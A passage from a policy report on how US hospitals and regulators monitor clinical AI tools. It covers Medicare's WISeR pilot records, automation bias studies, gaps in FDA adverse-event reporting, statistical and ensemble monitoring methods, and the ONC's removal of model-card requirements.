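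Most of what is known comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, against the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of over 800 more on 27 October. These include demands that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March, described by Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*:

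| Vendor and state | What CMS complained of | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases without a decision letter, some 23 days old, against a three-day limit | Took "full responsibility"; most causes now resolved |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients | Technical problems after a late start; now meeting deadlines |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the records |
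| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the records |

CMS found these problems within weeks and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. A small hospital has nothing like this leverage over a vendor. But most of the faults were easy to see, because noticing a missed deadline or a blank letter takes no clinical judgement. Only the letter to Virtix questioned the decisions themselves. EFF had also asked for any tests of the vendors' AI for accuracy, bias or invented information, and after the September release it wrote that little was known about the AI systems.

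Innovaccer had also warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS went ahead on schedule. An agency that looked only at approval rates would have seen a 100% approval rate in Ohio while nobody was reviewing the requests.

In Texas, the AI approved about 62% of requests on first submission, and the figure rose to 84% after physicians at the vendor, Cohere Health, reviewed the rest. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* took these figures from Washington Post Intelligence in June, four months before the October release. Some later accounts, including Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), present them alongside the October records. Nonalgorithmic also points out that the physicians approved 58% of the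 requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

That is not an error rate, because the AI may have been right to pass unclear requests to a person, and some doctors may have sent missing documents in the meantime. The figures also can't show whether the AI should have approved the 62%, since nobody reports having checked. Still, a monitor can calculate numbers like these from a log of decisions alone, and a sudden change in them would be a good reason to look more closely.

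The payment terms discourage careful review. Vendors earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and a clinician must review every denial. But a low quality score cuts a vendor's pay by only 5–10%, according to EFF. CMS also has a conflict of interest, since it designed the pilot to save money and chose the launch date.

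An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that hospitals had added staff for the paperwork, and that procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish were taking four to eight weeks just to win approval. A report from Senator Cantwell's office describes a patient in the state whose back pain kept him housebound. The pilot denied his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he first applied. CMS's letters do not show how individual patients fared, and Hanson notes that they do not prove anyone lost necessary care.

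Nonalgorithmic argues that WISeR, despite its faults, shows the value of a public body that checks vendors and keeps records. That seems right, though the public saw the records only because EFF sued. A public monitor for hospital AI would do more good if it had to publish its findings, because rural hospitals need to learn about a product's problems without waiting for a lawsuit.

CMS would not automatically have the same leverage over the vendors of hospitals' AI tools. It pays the WISeR vendors directly, whereas hospitals choose and pay for their own chart-summary and note-writing tools. The pilot could also end before its planned finish at the end of 2031. The law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents in Congress could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot.

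### What someone at the hospital still has to do

Even the organisations that pool data expect hospitals to test products locally. ACR recognises radiology departments that manage AI well, and its *Site Attestation Information* requires them to have local experts assess each model on local data. Bam and colleagues are stricter, and argue that a hospital should deploy a model only if it can show that the model works for its patients.

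A large hospital can meet that standard, but a small one has so few cases that the standard could rule out almost every product. It would be more realistic to let a small hospital rely on pooled evidence for a product's general accuracy, and ask it to check what the pooled data do not cover.

Someone at the hospital still has to find the cause of a local change. Coombs and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that agrees with the radiologists less often after a scanner upgrade. The registry can show that agreement fell, and when, but hospital staff have to connect the fall with the upgrade and raise it with the vendor.

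Hospitals also find new uses for a tool. Coombs and colleagues describe pressure from other departments to use an imaging model for something its makers did not intend, and they advise treating such a use as a new product that needs its own test. General-purpose models make the problem harder because a clinician can start a new use by typing a different question, without asking anyone, and only the hospital can decide whether to allow it.

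Pooled monitoring is also too slow to protect the patient being treated. Coombs and colleagues recommend that hospitals review their figures every month. If a summary misstates a diagnosis, a monthly report may eventually help fix the product, but that patient depends on the clinician checking the summary against the original note.

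## How are AI failures in care noticed and reported?

Suppose the chart summary that changed "severe" aortic stenosis to "moderate" had appeared in ordinary care instead of in San Diego's test. Before anyone could learn from it, a clinician would have to recognise the mistake, connect it with the AI tool and report it. The report would then have to reach someone who could compare it with cases from other hospitals. This process can fail at any step, and for most errors it probably fails early.

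### Recognising the mistake

Clinicians often follow wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A marketed product should be wrong less often, so it would mislead readers less often, but they might also be less suspicious of it.

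Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with planted errors. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

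Kahl and colleagues point out that a missing fact is harder to spot than a false one. Omissions are also more common. They cite a study of 450 clinical notes that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a rate of 1.47% for invented content. Newer models still omit facts. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 study in which 25 of 100 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had omissions and 2 had invented content, though only one summary carried a risk of moderate harm.

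Physicians catch some AI fabrications. In an audit reported in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from the draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false procedures. The audit also found omissions in six drafts. When the same physicians wrote the notes for those six cases by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, so many of the missing facts may not have mattered much.

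All this depends on clinicians reading the draft closely. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital and found 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. On average, these users said they checked 70% of outputs line by line, but people may well overstate how carefully they check, so the true figure could be lower. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, and 64% of the users had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. Most of these users used the public version of ChatGPT or similar tools, so the hospital may have no record of what they typed or what came back.

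Some harmful AI advice gets into patients' records. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits. In 67 of these, the advice appeared in the final documentation. The model's advice also fully mitigated existing risks in 118 visits. A later randomised trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators linked no serious events to the tool. Most bad advice may therefore do no visible harm, which would give nobody an obvious reason to look for it.

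### From a mistake to a report

A clinician who later reads the mistaken "moderate" in a signed note has little reason to suspect AI, because the error looks like it was made by the physician who accepted the text.

A human error can also be reported as an injury involving an AI device. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who later developed serious chest pain after a false negative result from HeartFlow, a test that analyses heart scans. The event was reported to the FDA as an injury involving the device, but HeartFlow then traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

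To find the cause of an AI error, an investigator needs to know the tool's input, its output and the model version. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* that ordinary safety reports usually have no place for these details. If the vendor has since changed the model, the investigator may be unable to reproduce the error.

Many clinicians who recognise a problem will not report it. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that hospitals' official records leave out more than 95% of the adverse events documented in patients' charts. That estimate covers all kinds of events, and AI errors might be reported more or less often. If they were reported at the same rate, the 2,000 dangerous errors a year in the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals would produce fewer than 100 reports a year, or about one per hospital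 each decade.

Asking clinicians directly is of limited help. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 notes. The pilot was meant to develop a way to check notes for safety problems, but the physicians rated only 356 notes (4.7%).

Some failures never look like incidents. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. No doctor would think to report it as a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA would never learn that it did not work.

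### Where reports go in the United States

One of the San Diego summaries left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, even though her medication had been changed for it. The physician asked whether the model might be biased against considering women's symptoms. One case is not enough to tell, so someone would have to collect many summaries and check whether the tool leaves out such conditions more often than others.

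American hospitals have three main channels for reporting failures. The first is the hospital's own safety reporting system, where any staff member can usually file a report and safety staff decide whether to investigate. A report may lead to a quick local fix, but a small hospital will rarely see the same AI error often enough to recognise a pattern.

The second is a patient safety organisation, a body that collects reports from many hospitals and looks for common causes. Congress created the system in 2005, and participation is voluntary. Federal law keeps material that a hospital prepares for such an organisation confidential and largely out of lawsuits, but it does not protect the underlying medical record. These organisations can collect reports about chart summaries, but they will learn of an AI error only if someone at the hospital recognised it as one.

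The third is the FDA, whose device-reporting regulation sets legal deadlines:

| Who must report | What | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | 10 working days | FDA and the manufacturer |
| Hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | 10 working days | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days | FDA |
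| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | 5 working days | FDA |

These deadlines run from when the hospital or manufacturer learns of the event. A hospital does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, though it may choose to. If a clinician noticed the wrong stenosis grade before it harmed the patient, the manufacturer might have to report the error, but only after somebody had told the manufacturer about it.

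The FDA deadlines do not apply to a chart summariser that is not a medical device. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen attribute part of the gap in federal oversight to the FDA's decision to focus enforcement on automated AI with no physician involved. A summary that a physician is supposed to check is outside that focus. If such a summary contributed to a death, the hospital could record the case internally and send it to a patient safety organisation, but the device rules would not require it to tell the FDA or the vendor. American frontier-AI laws would not require a report of a single death either, and the EU's incident duties for AI products do not help an American hospital.

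### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE, and several teams have searched it for reports involving AI. Their counts differ because they covered different devices and periods, and because these reports are hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes screening reports by hand because the official device names have no codes for AI.

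Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia analysed 266 events involving AI-enabled medical devices, reported over six years. *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* reports that 16% of the events harmed patients and another 66% were hazards that could have done so. Problems acquiring the data the AI needed occurred in 82% of events, while 11% involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithm. Problems with how people used the device were more common in events that harmed patients. Checking locally how staff use a tool could therefore prevent some harms that testing the model would not reveal.

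*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices and found 489 reports about only 36 of them. The reports were of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in its table account for 82%. Manufacturers classed 91% of the events as malfunctions. Only two events were deaths, both of glucose meter users, and both reports described the death as unrelated to the meter.

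Many of the reports contain too little information for an outsider to learn much from them. Babic and colleagues counted how often four basic facts were missing:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

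Nobody can therefore use these reports to check whether an AI device fails more often in rural hospitals. The reports also don't show how often anyone used a device, so a product with 200 reports may be safer than one with two, and its manufacturer may just be more diligent about reporting. Many of the glucose meter reports concerned users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

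The news investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a growing number of injury claims about devices with added AI. The increase may come from worse products, wider use or more attention to AI, and the database can't show which.

Some faults also can't be detected from a form that covers a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient they have an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients the same 80% and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, and a person can see this only by looking at all 100 cases together.

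### Statistical tests with guaranteed error rates

A hospital or vendor that cannot count on reports can look for changes in the data, but it then needs labels that show which outputs were right. Labels are expensive because a clinician often has to supply them. Two research groups have proposed ways to monitor AI with fewer labels.

Dolin, Li and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that most monitoring today is occasional, manual and too late. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. That review examined gaps in what manufacturers report, so some of the other tools may have plans that their manufacturers did not disclose.

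Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of tests:

1. Compare recent patients with those from before deployment. A change in the patients' characteristics can be detected without labels. A change in how those characteristics relate to the disease requires labels.
2. If something has changed, label enough cases to test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount.
3. If it has, find the group of patients for whom performance fell most, label more cases from that group, and recalibrate the model.

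For the second step, let M₀ be the tool's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest acceptable fall. The two hypotheses are:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ (any fall is tolerable)

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ (the fall is too large)

The test raises an alarm only when the data would be unlikely if performance had not fallen (H₀). The hospital chooses in advance how often it will accept a false alarm, commonly 5% of the time. It can also calculate how many cases it needs for a good chance of detecting a real fall. Informal spot checks don't let the hospital set a false alarm rate or work out its chance of detecting a fall.

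The first step suits a small hospital because every patient adds to the sample, including those without the disease. Suppose the share of patients over 80 rises from 20% to 30% at the invented hospital with 1,000 admissions a year. By the formula used earlier for sepsis, the hospital would need 137 admissions, or about seven weeks of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would then know that its patients were older, but not whether the tool worked less well for them.

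In the second step, the hospital again has too few cases. Suppose it will tolerate a fall in its sepsis tool's sensitivity from 80% to 75%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the true figure drops to 65%. With a 5% limit on false alarms, it needs about 125 sepsis cases, or two and a half years' worth. That is twice the 63 cases it needed to detect any change, because it must now show that the fall is larger than it tolerates.

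Dolin and colleagues suggest that a hospital can reduce the labelling by having clinicians label the most informative cases first, or by using a substitute for the true answer, such as a billing code or an early laboratory result. They warn that substitutes add errors and can become less reliable over time. Epic's first sepsis model supports their warning, since its billing-code definition of sepsis partly explains why Epic's figures looked better than Michigan's.

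Running many tests also creates false alarms. A hospital that ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing had changed. Statistical methods can control this risk, but a small hospital would need software or a statistician to apply them. Dolin and colleagues present a framework and a list of open problems, but no trial in a working hospital.

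They also exclude generative models, whose outputs can vary for the same input, but parts of the method could still apply. A vendor could test whether the notes entering its chart summariser had become longer, which needs no labels and might have given early warning of San Diego's text-limit problem. If clinicians marked each sampled summary as acceptable or not, the vendor could also test whether the acceptable share had fallen, though each mark would take a clinician about ten minutes of reading.

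### Stanford's ensemble method

Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a method that gives a warning about each case while the radiologist is still looking at it. They built it for commercial AI that detects bleeding in the brain. The hospital does not need access to the inner workings of the commercial product:

1. Engineers train five other models, each with a different design, to find bleeding on the same kind of scan.
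2. For each new scan, the commercial product and the five models give separate answers.
3. The system counts how many of the five agree with the product, from none to all.
4. The radiologist sees whether this should raise or lower confidence in the product's answer, and can accept it, look more closely or ask for a second opinion.

Once the five models are trained, a new case needs no label. Fang and colleagues tested the system on nearly 3,000 scans. When the product had reported bleeding, the warnings improved accuracy whether bleeding was common or rare, and the benefit clearly outweighed the false alarms. When the product had reported no bleeding, the result depended on how common bleeding was. Where it was rare, the product was nearly always right, and false alarms often outweighed the gains. A small hospital that scans mostly low-risk patients might therefore do best to show warnings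 only for positive results.

Agreement does not prove that a result is accurate. The ensemble tended to fail on very faint bleeds and on features that resemble bleeding, both of which radiologists also find difficult. Its performance also differed by sex, age and race, probably in part because some groups were scarce in the training data. Training the five models requires labelled scans, so the method moves much of the labelling to the start. The benefit of extra training data began to level off at about a quarter of the full dataset, but a hospital with few scans would still need somebody else to build the ensemble.

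Fang and colleagues accept this and propose that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. They suggest that an independent body, such as the American College of Radiology, could oversee the monitoring. A vendor could spread the cost across its customers, but one that builds both the product and its monitor may repeat the same mistakes in both.

The method would need changes before it could check text. Models can give identical yes-or-no answers about a scan, but their summaries of a chart will differ even when all are good. A system could instead extract specific facts, such as diagnoses and doses, from each summary and compare them. If four models wrote "severe" and one wrote "moderate", the physician would know where to look. Omissions would be harder to catch, because the models might all leave out the same fact, and their agreement would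 then be falsely reassuring. Fang and colleagues expect the approach to work for other clinical uses but tested it only on brain scans.

### A shared reporting system

In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI called for voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI safety events. As Palmieri and colleagues summarise the guidance, hospitals would record AI incidents in their existing safety systems and send confidential reports, without identifying details, to independent organisations. Pooling these reports could bring together cases that each hospital sees only once in several years.

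Mui and colleagues propose that hospitals first review AI failures internally, using a process modeled on the morbidity and mortality conference, a meeting where surgeons review a case that went badly to learn from it, not to assign blame. A review panel would classify each AI case in four steps: what exposed the weakness, how the error arose, how it affected care, and what the hospital will change. In one example, an AI tool accepted a record that wrongly listed methotrexate as a daily medicine. Taking the drug daily instead of weekly can be dangerous. The remedies included an automatic check of the dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review.

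Two reviewers, both co-authors of the paper, applied the scheme to five such examples, written as illustrations, and agreed on all 20 classifications. This suggests that the form is usable, but not that it would reduce harm.

The proposals share some practical problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define and categorise AI incidents differently and lack common reporting templates, and it offers a template. Without a common template, a registry could not easily tell whether two hospitals had encountered the same fault.

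Confidentiality is a harder problem because it conflicts with detail. A report about a rare illness at a 25-bed hospital could identify the patient, or at least the hospital, even with the names removed. But leaving out the setting would repeat the worst gap in the FDA's data. Recording the hospital's type and size instead of its name would be a reasonable compromise. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* warns that when report details are not public, other health systems lose the chance to learn from them and act early. A shared system would have to publish its findings about products even if it kept the individual reports private.

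The burden of this work matters most to small hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and question whether thousands of organisations should each do it independently. To limit the burden on clinicians, Mui and colleagues ask them only for the clinical facts, the AI's output and what a safe output would have been. An investigator would add the technical details where possible. But their review group includes clinical, informatics and patient safety staff, and a critical access hospital may not have all of these. Several small hospitals could share a panel, or a patient safety organisation could run one for them.

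A shared system would also receive noisy reports, including duplicates, users' own mistakes, and cases in which the AI was in use but didn't cause the problem. Some reports would be hard to follow up. The glucose meter's manufacturer told the FDA that it had tried several times to follow up on one report and got no answer, and a hospital registry would have the same difficulty. The registry could tolerate some noise if it treated reports as leads to investigate, not as a measure of a product's safety. Measuring safety would require knowing how many times hospitals had used the product, so Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose tracking harms and near misses per exposure. A vendor could supply the number of summaries its tool had written, but reports would still undercount the errors.

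Babic and colleagues would have manufacturers file more than incident reports. Every three months, a manufacturer would also report to the FDA on its device's performance and on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. These reports could reveal gradual or widespread problems that no single case shows. But the requirement would apply only to medical devices, so it might not cover the San Diego summariser.

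*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* suggests learning from the systems that monitor approved drugs for side effects. Those systems combine reports from many places to find rare harms. A drug's formula normally stays the same, but a vendor can replace an AI model between reports. An AI registry would therefore need the model version in every report, and often only the vendor knows it.

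For now, hospitals can ignore the call for shared reporting without risking their accreditation. The Joint Commission had not made the guidance a requirement when Palmieri and colleagues wrote.

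## What do health and product rules require of each party?

No US federal rule requires anyone to test a chart summariser on the patients of the hospital that uses it. Device law, health IT certification and civil rights law each cover part of the work, but none sets a minimum number of cases or a pass mark. The European Union, England and Colorado have divided the duties differently.

### Where FDA oversight stops

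The FDA regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress took some decision support software out of that category through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January 2026, gives the agency's current reading of the act. Software stays outside device law if it meets all four of these conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and the CITI Program, a training provider, both describe:

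1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports the decisions of a health professional, and does not take them over.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The conditions sort hospital AI roughly as follows:

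| Product | Likely status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc's tool for finding bleeding on head scans | Device | It analyses images |
| An alarm for sepsis | Device, in the FDA's 2022 guidance | The clinician may have no time to review the reasons |
| A chart summary for a physician | Probably not a device | It condenses text that the physician can look up |
| Treatment advice given directly to patients | Generally a device | The user is not a health professional |

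These categories are less firm in practice. In 2022, the FDA named sepsis alarms as an example of a device, yet Epic has sold its sepsis model without FDA clearance.

The fourth condition matters most for generated text. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to allow independent review, so that "it is not the intent that the HCP [healthcare professional] rely primarily" on its recommendations. This condition concerns the product's intended purpose rather than how clinicians use it, so a vendor could probably meet it by linking each summary to the original notes, even if few physicians opened them. The links would also do little to reveal what a summary omitted.

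The FDA's 2026 guidance relaxed its approach to software that offers only one recommendation. In 2022 the agency had treated such software as a device. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) expects the change to let more products reach the market without prior FDA review. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA was imposing conditions Congress never wrote. They may have been right about the statute, but that does not show that the newly exempt software works.

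Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. FDA head Marty Makary said the new guidance would promote AI innovation, although the document does not specifically mention AI.

A few months earlier, the FDA had seemed to be moving towards closer monitoring. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a new evaluation. The American Hospital Association's call for risk-based monitoring was one of the replies. The request created no duties, and the FDA does not appear to have turned the replies into a monitoring requirement. On 7 January 2026, five weeks after comments closed, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software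 devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

Even when a product is a device, the FDA mainly regulates the manufacturer, which must have evidence that the product works, handle complaints and report certain events. A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries, but device law does not require it to test the product on its own patients first.

### The model card

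For tools that the FDA does not review, the main federal source of information has been the model card, a standard description of how a model was built, tested and maintained. The model card came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the federal health department (HHS) that runs the certification programme for record systems. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021 (ONC, 2025). A rule for certified vendors therefore reaches nearly every hospital, including the smallest.

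ONC created the duty in a rule known as HTI-1, which it released in December 2023 and which applied to decision tools from 1 January 2025. Akin's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* (2024) explains that ONC had proposed 14 entries for predictive tools and finished with 31, in nine categories. The rule calls them source attributes. They include:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what the tool produces, what it is for and what it should not be used for
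- the data used to train and test it
- how well it performed, and whether it was fair to different groups
- how the developer would monitor and update it

Vendors had to give this information in plain language and make it available in the software, either directly or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule included an entry for results on local data, but a vendor without such results could mark it as unavailable. Hospitals could also add to and change the cards, so a hospital that had tested a tool could record its results there. Neither the hospital nor the vendor had to run the test.

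HTI-1 also required vendors to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. They had to analyse problems such as poor validity, unfairness and threats to safety, take steps to reduce them, and have a governance process for the data and the tool. They also had to publish a summary of these practices and review it every year. This duty was closer to monitoring than the other one because it required vendors to keep working on a tool after selling it.

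Both duties had limits that matter for general-purpose models. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the definition of a predictive tool, which covers any technology that learns from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" to support decisions. Large language models would probably qualify if a certified vendor supplied them to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Epic's chart summariser might have needed a card, although a vendor could argue that a summary is not one of the five listed outputs.

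The vendor did not need to describe a tool that its customer had built or that another company had supplied, even if the tool's output appeared inside the record system. The law firms Hooper Lundy and Crowell & Moring both note this limit. Duke's Scout was outside the rule for that reason, and the ChatGPT connection that OpenAI sells to hospitals most likely is too. A vendor that builds on another company's model also can't describe training data it has never seen. The card suited an older kind of product, for which one company collected the data, trained the model and sold it.

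### Why the government removed it

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would end both duties. It argued mainly that nobody used the cards. Vendors had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to read them, and ONC had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed or changed an entry. It also had no public evidence that the cards had led any hospital to test an algorithm on local data or remove a bad one.

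When ONC issued HTI-1, it estimated that hospitals with better information would choose better sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. In 2025 it concluded that the benefits it had described were not appearing.

ONC gave other reasons too. Vendors of certified software complained that they had duties that other technology companies did not, and ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to treat similar products alike. ONC also wanted to encourage innovation, and it cited President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which told agencies to review rules connected with the previous administration's AI policy. However, ONC had proposed the cards more than six months before that policy's main order.

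The complaint about uneven treatment is well founded, because hospitals would want the same facts about a summariser whether it came from Epic or a start-up. The argument based on lack of use is much weaker. The cards had been available for less than a year when ONC made its proposal. The vendors' letter that ONC cites to show clinicians' lack of interest dates from April 2025, three and a half months after the duty began, and the vendors had an obvious interest in making that claim. The rule did not require hospitals to publish how they used the cards, so the shortage of published evidence is unsurprising.

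The $3 billion forecast was hardly a fair test either, because most hospitals would need more than a year to choose a new sepsis model, install it and measure whether patients do better. But the forecast was optimistic from the start. It relied on hospitals being able to compare models and switch between them, and a hospital that gets all its models from its EHR vendor has little to compare.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removal, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that govern AI, buy it and oversee its safety, rather than clinicians. A committee deciding whether to buy a model has reason to read about its training data, though a nurse on a night shift does not. The committee might read the card only once, so low use at the bedside would be weak evidence about the card's value.

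The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The comparison can support either side. Few shoppers read a label every time they eat, but one who must avoid an ingredient depends on it. But a food label reports measurements of the product in the packet, while a vendor's card might report only how the model performed at other hospitals.

The card would have been most useful to a hospital like North Country in Vermont, whose vendor questionnaire covers many of the same subjects. A large system can test a product itself, so it has less need for the vendor's description. Still, a card could not have shown whether Epic's first sepsis model worked. A careful reader might have noticed how Epic defined sepsis, but would still have needed Michigan's data to learn how much the definition mattered.

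### What changes on 28 December 2026

ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO. The model-card and risk-management duties will then have lasted just under two years.

The agency did retreat on much else. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but removed 14. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule* (Pennic, 2026) notes that ONC kept the privacy, security, usability and quality-management requirements. ONC was therefore willing to change its mind after objections, which makes its decision to still remove the cards more striking.

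| Duty on the vendor | Until 27 December 2026 | From 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provide the 31 entries for its own predictive tools | Required | Not required |
| Let hospitals add to the entries and change them | Required | Not required |
| Analyse and reduce the tools' risks | Required | Not required |
| Review and update this information | Required | Not required |

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the final rule, ONC accepted that transparency has value but concluded that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. National Coordinator Tom Keane said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

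For many of these tools, the FDA is a poor substitute because it had narrowed its own oversight nine months earlier. A decision tool that meets the four conditions now gets no FDA review and is not required to have a model card.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predicts that vendors will have more time for their customers' particular needs and that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market. HHS estimates the savings at $108.1 million a year, with a present value of $1.55 billion, according to Pennic. Those figures cover the whole rule, so they do not show how much the model cards cost. A new competitor would save money under the rule, but a small hospital would find it harder to compare that competitor's product with the one its EHR vendor already offers.

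The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Hospitals and others in the health sector, by contrast, had asked for support with governance and help evaluating AI tools in their replies to HHS's request for information on AI, officials said in June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

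Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 entries into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with each model update. A large health system can probably get this. A critical access hospital has much less bargaining power, as the National Rural Health Association told HHS. Vendors may keep publishing cards voluntarily, since they have already prepared them and large customers will ask for them. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) also offers a template for them. But a card is of little use once the model changes, and vendors no longer have to update it.

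### The nondiscrimination rule

In May 2024, HHS issued the rule that ONC now relies on, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, including almost every hospital, and bars them from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about patient care. The rule's definition of these tools covers everything from a paper flowchart to a language model.

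Since 1 May 2025, each organisation has also had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

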